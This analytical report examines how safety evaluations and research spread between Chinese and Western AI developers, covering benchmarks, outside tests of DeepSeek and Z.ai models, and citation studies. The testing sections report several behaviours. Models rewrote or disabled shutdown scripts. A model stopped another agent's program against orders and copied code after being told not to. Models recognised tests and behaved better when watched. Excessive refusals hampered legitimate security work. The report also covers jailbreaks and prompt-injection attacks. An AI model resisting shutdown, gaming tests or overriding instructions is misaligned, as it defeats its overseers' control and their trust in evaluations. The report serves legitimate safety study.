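Most of the models come from companies other than these evaluators. Z.ai has come closest to bridging the gap between the two groups. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai had shared more than before about how it assessed risk, though reviewers still found such disclosures inadequate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out guidance that Concordia and Z.ai wrote together. It adopts warning levels from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory, and argues that open-weight models need a larger margin of safety because nobody can recall them once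 they are released.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has endorsed a system of danger thresholds much like the Western ones. So far it has adopted them only on paper. They would become a safety practice if Z.ai tested its own models against them before each release.

### Tests that began in China

CAICT has the most durable Chinese benchmark. The first edition, in April 2024, included questions on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. CAICT published new results every quarter, usually without attributing scores to companies. In mid-2025 Ding thought the benchmark was narrowing because the latest results covered only hallucination (invented facts). He later corrected himself in ChinAI after finding detailed tests of coding models he had missed.

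Those tests, from July 2025, covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. CAICT sorted them into four grades:

| CAICT grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The tests covered both faulty code and deliberate misuse. People without expert knowledge got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted 53.7% of CAICT's requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. A Western security tester would check for the same problems, which have little to do with political content.

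CAICT's 2026 round is broader, with tests of AI agents and smartphones as well as coding models. Companies register to take part, and CAICT issues certificates they can show customers. This gives companies a commercial reason to join, but also a reason to enter only the models they expect to pass.

Other Chinese safety benchmarks soon stopped receiving updates. In ChinAI, Ding found that the SuperCLUE group had last updated its safety test in January 2024, four months after launching it, although it updated its other benchmarks about once a week. Flames, a test of values from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Developers may still have used both tests privately. Ding wondered whether Chinese companies would come to rely on international tests, and a few months later DeepSeek published its supplement, which used six of them.

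Researchers have also built tests from Chinese law. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) introduced CNSafe, which has 3,100 questions in 31 categories taken from China's security requirements for generative AI. A harder version combines the questions with common jailbreak methods, the same kinds that researchers around the world use.

CAICT also draws openly on foreign work. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT cites a German study of jailbreaks and a list of ten common weaknesses in language models from OWASP, an international software security group. These citations are better evidence of influence than similarity between tests would be, because they name the source.

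### Which risks each side tests

CAICT compared Chinese and foreign benchmarks and found that they use similar methods but focus on different subjects, according to AI Safety in China. Foreign tests concentrate on severe risks and malicious intent, and Chinese tests on compliance with China's laws, policies and values.

CAICT's work mostly fits that description. Its November 2025 safety report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered the danger unlikely in the near term. But Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia test for several of the dangers that CAICT leaves out. Several Beijing institutes now do so too, using their own benchmark, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented in February 2026. What the tests cover now differs among Chinese institutions as well as between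 China and the West.

The Shanghai laboratory also tests for persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the list of risks in its safety framework in April 2025. The laboratory published its experiments three months later.

The two sides differ more in the tests that companies don't publish in full. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes hacking exercises, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, on networks of 25 to 50 machines. Outsiders can read about such exercises but can't download them, so Chinese evaluators have to build their own versions, as the Shanghai laboratory did with PACEbench, or rely on simpler public tests.

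### Where the tests overlap

The table lists tests used on both sides. It includes safety researchers as well as developers.

| Test | Origin | Chinese users | Western users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Stanford University | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia | Anthropic, xAI |
| WMDP | Center for AI Safety and partners | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia | xAI |
| BioLP-Bench | Independent researcher | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia | xAI |
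| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia | Anthropic |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia | xAI |
| StrongREJECT | Mainly University of California, Berkeley | Concordia, the *RealSafe-R1* team | OpenAI |
| BBQ | New York University | DeepSeek | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety and American universities | DeepSeek | Cisco |
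| CyberGym | University of California, Berkeley | Z.ai | Anthropic |
| BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF | Peking University | Alibaba | Allen Institute for AI, IBM |

*RealSafe-R1* (2025) retrained R1 to refuse more harmful requests and measured the result with StrongREJECT, XSTest and a set of harmful prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The Western tests helped researchers change a Chinese model as well as grade it.

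The overlap with xAI shows why a shared test doesn't prove direct contact. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 reported results on WMDP, BioLP-Bench, Cybench and MASK, all of which the Shanghai laboratory had used a month earlier. Neither needed to copy the other, because the tests were public and inexpensive to run. The influence on both came from the American researchers who wrote the tests.

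Only the last row of the table covers work that began in China. The Peking University datasets were easier to use abroad because they had English text and labels that others could reuse. Most other Chinese tests are less useful abroad, since a company in California has little reason to measure compliance with Chinese content rules. PACEbench is more likely to be adopted because it covers a danger that Western developers already test for.

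A safety test can be written in Chinese without China's involvement. MLCommons, a US-based industry consortium, created AILuminate to grade chatbots on twelve kinds of hazard. In 2025 it developed a trial Chinese version with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up. The test can show whether a Western chatbot is less safe in Chinese than in English, even if no Chinese developer uses it.

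## What outside testing of released models finds

A company can promise to red-team its models, publish safety scores and still release a model that helps an attacker. Outside testers can check for this by trying the released model. In 2026 tests, some Chinese models behaved more safely than their predecessors but still helped with dangerous work that the most cautious American models refuse.

### Shutdown tests of DeepSeek's models

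Results from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which scores each model for capability and safety, suggest uneven progress. On 29 May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. On 12 August, it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform between the two reports, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests. The platform also covers Western models, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that Chinese models in particular have become more dangerous.

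In November, Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a more detailed test of a single model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. Concordia tested the model through an API, an online connection that lets a tester send requests and read the replies. It compared the model with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's previous version.

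In some tests, the model could interfere with the script that would turn it off. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (protections added around the model) and in 12% with them.

Guardrails helped less against people trying to misuse the model. When Concordia attacked the safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, so in at least one area they restored less than half of the lost points.

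Another Chinese group had published a confusingly similar shutdown figure a month earlier. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on a different DeepSeek model, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 |
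| Results reported | 26 November 2026 | Late October 2026 |
| Link to DeepSeek | DeepSeek paid for the tests | No funding or special access |
| Unsafe behaviour | Rewriting shutdown scripts | Disabling shutdown software |
| Higher rate | 40%, without guardrails | 39%, after a warning of imminent shutdown |
| Lower rate | 12%, with guardrails | 2%, when told to allow shutdown |

The 40% and 39% come from different models and different tests, so neither figure confirms the other. The lower rates also have different causes. Fangcun got its 2% by telling the model to allow the shutdown, which suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and would obey a clear order. That is encouraging for people who download a model, since they don't get the developer's guardrails but can still give it instructions. But in a longer task, the same model stopped another AI agent's program to free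 up memory, despite an order not to interfere with it.

Both groups found that the newer DeepSeek models were safer than earlier ones. Their agreement makes the improvement more believable, since DeepSeek paid only one of them. Fangcun saw progress in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. These have little to do with political content, so compliance with China's content rules probably does not explain the improvement.

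Some of the improvement may not be real, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a well-known Anthropic test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. A newer model may therefore do better than its predecessor only because it behaves well when it notices the test.

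Comparisons between countries have the same problem. American models used to be better at spotting tests, which gave them more opportunity to behave well for the tester and may have exaggerated their lead in safety. If Chinese models have caught up at spotting tests, the measured gap could shrink without them becoming any safer in ordinary use. Test awareness could also make a model look less safe, since a model that treats a shutdown as fictional may prevent it when it would not prevent a real one. Concordia and Fangcun both saw frequent signs of test awareness, so their shutdown figures are poor estimates of what the models would do outside a test.

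### Hacking and biology tests of Z.ai's models

Testers outside China have concentrated on Z.ai, whose models were the strongest open-weight ones at hacking in mid-2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing a working attack.

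GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

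SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while SaferAI's tasks probably looked more like ordinary technical work, so the two evaluations don't necessarily conflict. A refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of requests. A high rate isn't always good, because similar caution stopped Hugging Face from using leading closed models to investigate the attack on its systems.

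Weak safeguards matter more as a model becomes more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, estimates that it is six to seven months behind.

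Anthropic published the harshest assessment of GLM-5.3's safeguards on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers see open-weight models as dangerous, so its results need support from others.

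In October, Irregular, an AI security firm, provided evidence supporting Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. The model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The result doesn't bear on Anthropic's claim that Claude's safeguards were strong.

The two sets of capability results are more consistent than they look, because they compare GLM-5.3 with American models of different ages. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for its own Mythos model, which it had announced in the spring. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was newer than GLM-5.3, completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A Chinese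 model a few months behind the leaders would be expected to come close to the older American model and trail the newer one.

These tests also show that a model's behaviour can reveal little about its developer's precautions. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do more safety testing. The delay may have given defenders time to prepare, but a test of the finished model would not detect it.

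Z.ai had described how it tried to stop GLM-5.3 from reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes, during training. Irregular nevertheless found that the model repeatedly reached correct answers by copying code from memory after being told not to. Z.ai's precautions may still have worked as intended, because they were meant to stop automatic graders from accepting faulty or unfinished work, and a correct solution copied from memory would pass such a check.

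### Why the Chinese models do worse

Most of these comparisons put a Chinese open-weight model against an American closed one, so they can't show whether a poor result comes from where the developer is based or from its decision to publish the weights. Results for Western open-weight models such as Llama or gpt-oss would help, but the tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai rarely include them.

Limited evidence suggests Western models have similar weaknesses. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a blog summary of a benchmark, reports that jailbreaks raised the success rate of attacks on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick from near zero to about 30%. The rate exceeded 30% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash but stayed negligible for Claude. The Next Web reports that the American nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request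 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude is therefore an unusually high standard, and both Anthropic and SaferAI used it. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Grok might have shown a much smaller difference between China and the West.

**Chinese developers may do less to train their models to refuse dangerous work.** The best evidence that training matters comes from comparisons among Chinese models. CAISI ran all of them on its own servers without outside filters, so a filter can't explain why GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the others. Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was much more reluctant than its predecessor to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly less reluctant than the other models, two of which were Chinese. Safety training evidently varies a good deal within China.

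It is harder to tell how much Chinese safety training lags behind American training. When CAISI tested safeguards, the American models had their developers' filters switched on and the Chinese models had none. This reflects what users of each would encounter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. CAISI had versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without those filters, which would have allowed a more equal comparison, but it used them only to measure capability.

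A downloaded model lacks the protections on its developer's servers, which can make a large difference to test results. In Concordia's test of a DeepSeek model, guardrails cut shutdown tampering from 40% to 12%. The year before, DeepSeek's own filter had greatly raised R1's HarmBench score. A company can therefore have serious safety practices even if its model does poorly when tested without these protections.

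A responsible business can protect a downloaded model with a new filter such as Shieldstral, which Mistral released in the same week as SaferAI's results. An attacker has no reason to add one, and can also remove the refusals trained into the weights. Closed models have had a similar problem when their developers let customers retrain them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were as easy to remove as R1's.

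The tests may also reflect what Western developers care about most. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited in The Next Web, says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology. The advocacy group HRIC (2026) cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A company that focused on meeting those standards could do badly on a biology test despite working hard on what its own regulator calls safety.

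Different priorities can't be the whole explanation, since Concordia and Fangcun are Chinese and also found weaknesses. But the tests they borrowed may reflect some Western priorities. DeepSeek's own test of R1 is better evidence because its staff chose all 28 topics, although an American model graded the answers. Even on those topics, R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as Claude.

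## Citations, co-authorship and research conferences

Test results rarely show where a developer learned its methods. Research papers are more helpful because they name their co-authors and cite the earlier work they draw on. Researchers have used this information to measure contact between China and the United States across all AI research, but they have much less data on safety.

### Top partners who are drifting apart

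By simple counts, the United States and China appear to collaborate closely on AI research. Their researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) calls China the Western world's leading collaborator on AI.

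Such counts tend to be higher for large countries. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France mattered more to Tunisia, accounting for about 15% of its international collaborations, compared with about 5% of Italy's.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, give this example and propose a way to allow for size. They collected nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, along with about 1.2 million other papers that cited them. For each year they drew one network of countries that wrote papers together and another of countries that cited each other. They then generated 500 random versions of each network. In these, every country kept roughly the same number of partner countries and the same total of joint papers or citations, but chance decided who its partners were. The score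 for any two countries is:

z = (observed − random mean) / random standard deviation

A score of zero means the two countries have as many links as expected from their totals, and a negative score means they have fewer. The invented figures below show how the score can fall while citations rise.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Citations between the two countries | 900 | 3,000 |
| Average in the random networks | 1,000 | 6,000 |
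| Standard deviation in the random networks | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| z | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Citations more than tripled, but the number that chance would produce rose sixfold because both countries had become much more active around the world.

The example uses standard deviations as large as the averages because the method tends to produce them. For a pair with thousands of links, the formula that Gallo and colleagues use gives roughly a geometric distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are almost equal. The score then simplifies to:

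z ≈ (observed / random mean) − 1

A score of −0.5 therefore means about half the expected number of links. Two countries can't have fewer than zero links, so the score for a large pair can't fall much below −1. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant when its score exceeds 2, but China and the United States could never reach −2, even if they stopped working together. The trend in their score is therefore more informative than its size. Gallo and colleagues also tried a version of the score that corrects for the extra variation in the random networks, and it showed the same trend and a stronger divergence.

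Researchers found that the American–Chinese score, which compares actual ties with expected ones, fell between 2000 and 2021 for both joint papers and citations. The raw numbers kept growing over the same period, and since 2008 the two countries have had more of both than any other pair. They lead the raw counts because they produce the most papers, but they fall short of the expected level because their ties with other countries have grown faster than their ties with each other.

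The decline began long before 2018, when the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative and started investigating researchers with Chinese connections, so political hostility can't explain all of it. Some of it may be only because more countries now have AI researchers worth working with.

Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and further from China, while Singapore, South Korea and India did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. A safety method could reach Beijing from California by way of Paris or Toronto, and a study of direct links between China and the United States would miss that route.

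The data on AI papers in this study stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed international collaboration up to 2025, using 1.4 million AI publications, and divided it into four phases:

| Years | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | The West leads a network with one centre |
| 2010–2016 | China rises and becomes a second centre |
| 2017–2021 | Collaboration peaks despite political strain |
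| 2022–2025 | The network splits along strategic lines |

Collaboration can reach a record level and still fall short of what the size of the two countries would predict, so the third phase need not contradict Gallo and colleagues, who found the two countries moving apart in those same years. The fourth phase matters more for safety, because nearly all work on the risks of large language models dates from those years. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changing pattern increasingly to political intervention and industrial strategy.

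Recent conference papers also suggest that direct collaboration is uncommon. The magazine WIRED examined 5,290 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, and found that 141 of them (2.7%) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). International collaboration in general is much more common. A Chinese index of AI research for early 2026 put it at 29.9%, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), though the two figures cover different sets of papers.

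### Who cites whom

Gallo and colleagues added citations in both directions together, so their score can't show which country draws more on the other's work. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated the two directions in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, but they studied all the sciences. They used 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022 to estimate how strongly researchers in each country favoured another country's work, after allowing for distance and for how much each city published.

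Chinese papers favoured American research far more than American papers favoured Chinese research, which they showed almost no tendency to cite. This pattern held across disciplines. Both countries cited their own research most. Their preference for working with each other was never strong and has weakened since 2015.

If this holds for AI safety, a Western method is more likely to be known in China than a Chinese method is in the West. That would fit the pattern in safety tests, where Chinese evaluators rely on Western benchmarks and few Chinese tests have Western users. But a difference in attention is not proof of influence, as Shalizi and Thomas warn.

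The imbalance may also have shrunk since 2022. AI News reports that Stanford's AI Index counted 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Western researchers who ignored those papers would miss much of the field. However, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) notes that citation totals also depend on the size and habits of each country's research community. China's is very large, and its members cite one another, so a Chinese paper can become one of the world's most cited without many Western readers.

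### Researchers who change countries

Much of the direct collaboration depends on people who have lived in both countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon et al., 2024) covers about 363,000 AI scientists and 5.4 million papers from 2000 to 2021. It compares scientists who had moved between the two countries with others who had not, matched by career length, number of papers and citations.

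| Scientists | Share of papers with co-authors in the other country |
|---|---|
| In China, moved from the United States | 54.5% |
| In China, had not moved from the United States | 2.8% |
| In the United States, moved from China | 42.2% |
| In the United States, had not moved from China | 1.5% |

Scientists who moved to China wrote 57% of their papers with colleagues in the United States immediately after the move and about 36% ten years later. Among scientists who moved to the United States, the share of papers written with colleagues in China rose from 45% to 51% over a decade.

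Moving abroad changes who scientists work with more than it changes who cites them. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers in all fields who had moved abroad once. After the move, they worked mostly with people in their new country, but the mix of countries their citations came from changed only slightly. Researchers usually write papers with people they know, but they can read papers from anywhere.

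This distinction matters if Ding is right that complex safeguards spread through people who work together. A scientist who has tested AI models for biological weapons risks in California and then takes a job in Shanghai can teach new colleagues how to run those tests. The professional norms that DiMaggio and Powell describe would spread in the same way. Neither study tracked what the scientists taught anyone, so the idea that safety skills move with them remains a plausible guess.

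Joint papers also attract more attention. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers published in the same year, with teams of the same size and lead authors at the same institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than those without throughout the period, and American-led papers with Chinese co-authors did so in the most recent five years. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded citations from the lead author's own country, so a preference for citing compatriots can't fully explain it. It may partly arise because the strongest researchers get the most offers to collaborate. Whatever the cause, a safety method in a joint paper is likely to reach more readers.

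### How much safety research China publishes

Safety research made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021, according to Semafor's account of a study by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a later analysis by the Observatory, ranked China second in the world for safety research, though China was less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole.

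That analysis also looked at the most-cited tenth of safety articles from each year. Of these, 44% had authors at American institutions, 18% at Chinese ones and 17% at European ones. The Observatory's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* reported a Chinese share of 20%. The Observatory describes its numbers as fuzzy estimates, so the two Chinese figures are best treated as the same.

China's leading institutions publish a lot of safety research, but other researchers cite it less. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

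| Institution | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 |

Articles from the two Chinese institutions averaged about 54 citations, and those from the three American ones about 80. Western researchers may be overlooking Chinese work, as the study by Wu and colleagues would suggest. The Chinese articles may also be newer, with less time to collect citations, or less useful to other researchers. The Observatory leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, so its data omit some Chinese research.

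Research on bias in AI is even more American. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers with authors in the United States, 79 with authors in Britain and 60 with authors in China. The American share of lead authors implies a total of about 690 papers, so roughly 9% had authors in China. The original model card template focused mainly on bias, so Chinese developers adopted a format that came from a field with few researchers in China. That may be one reason they so often leave the section on bias empty or brief.

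Concordia AI counted a narrower set of papers for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It included papers with a substantial Chinese contribution on the safety of large models or of AI for scientific research, and left out work on smaller models. Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports its figures.

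| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from about April 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to about May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The first two figures are averages and the last two are counts for single months, which conference deadlines can push up or down. Even so, an unusual month can't explain an increase from 15 to 57. The increase may not mean that safety has become a bigger priority, because research on large models of every kind has boomed since 2023.

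The two organisations clearly define safety research differently. The Observatory counts an average of about eight papers a month from Tsinghua alone, more than Concordia found in the whole of China in mid-2023. The Observatory evidently includes much work on older and smaller systems. People can therefore cite a credible figure to argue either that Chinese safety research is thriving or that it barely exists.

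Concordia's method may also make Chinese research look more Western than it is. Its categories, such as alignment, robustness and monitoring, come partly from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. A paper on a danger that worries only Chinese officials might not fit any of them. Concordia deliberately leaves out most of what Chinese writers call *anquan* in the sense of security, including the protection of data and computer systems.

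It is also not always obvious which papers are Chinese. The 11 leading research groups that Concordia identified in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. They also included ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose safety research came from staff in the United States. AlShebli and colleagues classify scientists by where they work, so they would count the Microsoft group as Chinese and the ByteDance group as American. Staff at companies like these can also share safety methods between China and the United States through internal messages, which citation counts would not record.

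### Western ideas in Chinese safety papers

No published study appears to have measured how often Chinese and Western safety papers cite each other, but individual papers show that Chinese researchers have built on Western work.

In an early case from 2021, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, wrote an article with colleagues about the risks of AI as capable as people at most tasks. The article summarised ways to keep such a system under control, drawing on *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper written mainly by researchers at Google and OpenAI. A Concordia analyst described the article on the Effective Altruism Forum.

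Western safety ideas had therefore reached people who advised Beijing at least two years before the first government summit on AI safety, through books and papers rather than any agreement between governments. The next step still depended on the state, because the readers who mattered were official advisers. Haas's epistemic communities work this way, and published research and government influence therefore seem more like two stages of one process than rivals.

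By 2024, Chinese researchers were changing Western methods as well as summarising them. Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese institute, the International Digital Economy Academy, tried to improve on it with a library of safety guidelines from which the system picks the ones that suit each request. Yang Yaodong of Peking University published work on "weak-to-strong correction" within about five months of an OpenAI paper on "weak-to-strong generalization". Both concern how a weaker model can help guide a stronger one. The methods differ, but the timing and the unusual shared phrase make it likely that OpenAI's paper influenced Yang's work.

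The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has also recognized work by a Chinese company. Its list of the best safety papers of 2023 included one by ByteDance's Responsible AI team on unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular material. But that team worked in the United States, so the case is weak evidence about whether Americans read safety research from China.

Chinese researchers have since taken up interpretability, another subject that Western laboratories developed. It is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In 2024 Concordia AI noted relatively little research on it in China, but by 2026 its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* was covering new Chinese papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to specific parts of its network. Anthropic and other Western groups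 had worked on this for years. Caixin reports that AI research in mainland China concentrates more heavily on popular topics than American research does, so a safety topic may attract few researchers there until it becomes popular and then spread quickly.

### What a citation count would need

A researcher could fill the gap by taking Chinese and Western safety papers on the same subject and sorting their references by country. The results would need a baseline, since a Western paper might have few Chinese references only because there are few influential Chinese papers to cite.

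The Observatory's figures provide a rough one. Suppose a Western safety paper has 50 references, all to highly cited safety articles, and its authors pay no attention to country. If 18% of those articles have Chinese authors, the paper should contain about nine of them. The standard deviation is:

√(50 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 2.7

By chance alone, the number of Chinese references would usually fall between 4 and 14, so a paper with only five is not evidence that its authors neglect Chinese work. Two such papers together should have about 18, usually between 11 and 25, which is still too wide a range to show anything except an extreme bias. Measuring the Chinese share to within three percentage points would take about 630 references, or 13 papers of this length. In practice, it would take more, because authors tend to cite several articles by the same group, so one decision can add five references.

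The count would also have to separate different kinds of reference. A Chinese team that runs an American test and reports the score adds one citation to the total, but so does a team that mentions the test in a list of related work and may have read only its title.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics, two fields with overlapping concerns and a history of mutual suspicion, shows how little a reference can mean. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 95.4% of the papers it examined from the two fields did not engage with the other field, and that even among those that did refer to it, most made no real use of its ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studied co-authorship instead, on the grounds that citations are a noisy sign of how people receive one another's work. Chinese and Western safety researchers disagree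 less openly than researchers in those two fields, but they can just as easily mention each other's work politely in an introduction without using it.

There is also a gap between research and what companies do. Of the 28 leading Chinese safety groups that Concordia identified in 2026, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one in ten of the papers. A professor at Tsinghua can publish an excellent test that no Chinese company runs on a new model. Chinese companies seldom had safety results ready at launch, even as Chinese safety papers multiplied. The research may still reach companies later, as students take jobs with developers. The essayist Nick Corvino, cited by EconoTimes, says that China has few established full-time jobs for independent safety researchers, which gives graduates another reason to join a company.

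### Conferences as a meeting place

Large research conferences bring together university researchers and company staff from both countries. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Chinese researchers and companies were prominent at NeurIPS in San Diego, and describes a student from Toronto visiting ByteDance's stand. Companies use such stands largely to recruit, and a new employee who has run safety tests elsewhere brings that experience along.

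In the NeurIPS papers, American and Chinese researchers used each other's models more often than they wrote together. WIRED found that Meta's Llama was a key part of more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, while Alibaba's Qwen featured in more than 60 with American authors. Together these outnumber the 141 papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote jointly, although some papers may belong to both groups. A researcher who works with a model for months learns more about its weaknesses than one who only cites it, but the developer may never hear about them.

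Conferences can also impose a practice directly, without government involvement. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. A year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist, on which authors now state whether they have described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, so a team from Alibaba has to answer the same question as one from Google.

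The checklist is still a weak requirement. Authors can reply that the question doesn't apply, or answer no and explain why. It also covers only the paper, so the company can release its next commercial model without answering anything. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this is mild coercion by a professional body, and it encourages authors to adopt the practice in name only. Peer review could be stronger, because a reviewer can demand a missing test, as *Nature*'s reviewers did with DeepSeek. At the leading AI conferences, reviewers don't see the authors' names, which gives a little-known Chinese group a fairer hearing than it might get from readers choosing what to cite.

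Joint authorship sometimes extends to documents that developers could use. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nongovernmental organisation with links to the United Nations, released two standards for testing generative AI and large language models. Concordia reports that staff of China's Ant Group wrote most of the standard on language models. People from Baidu, Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped write or review the two standards. One standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", where a system does more than its users intended. Few other documents have involved the leading developers of both countries in work on the same safety tests. Their participation doesn't show that any of them later ran the tests, which would take far more commitment than reviewing a draft.

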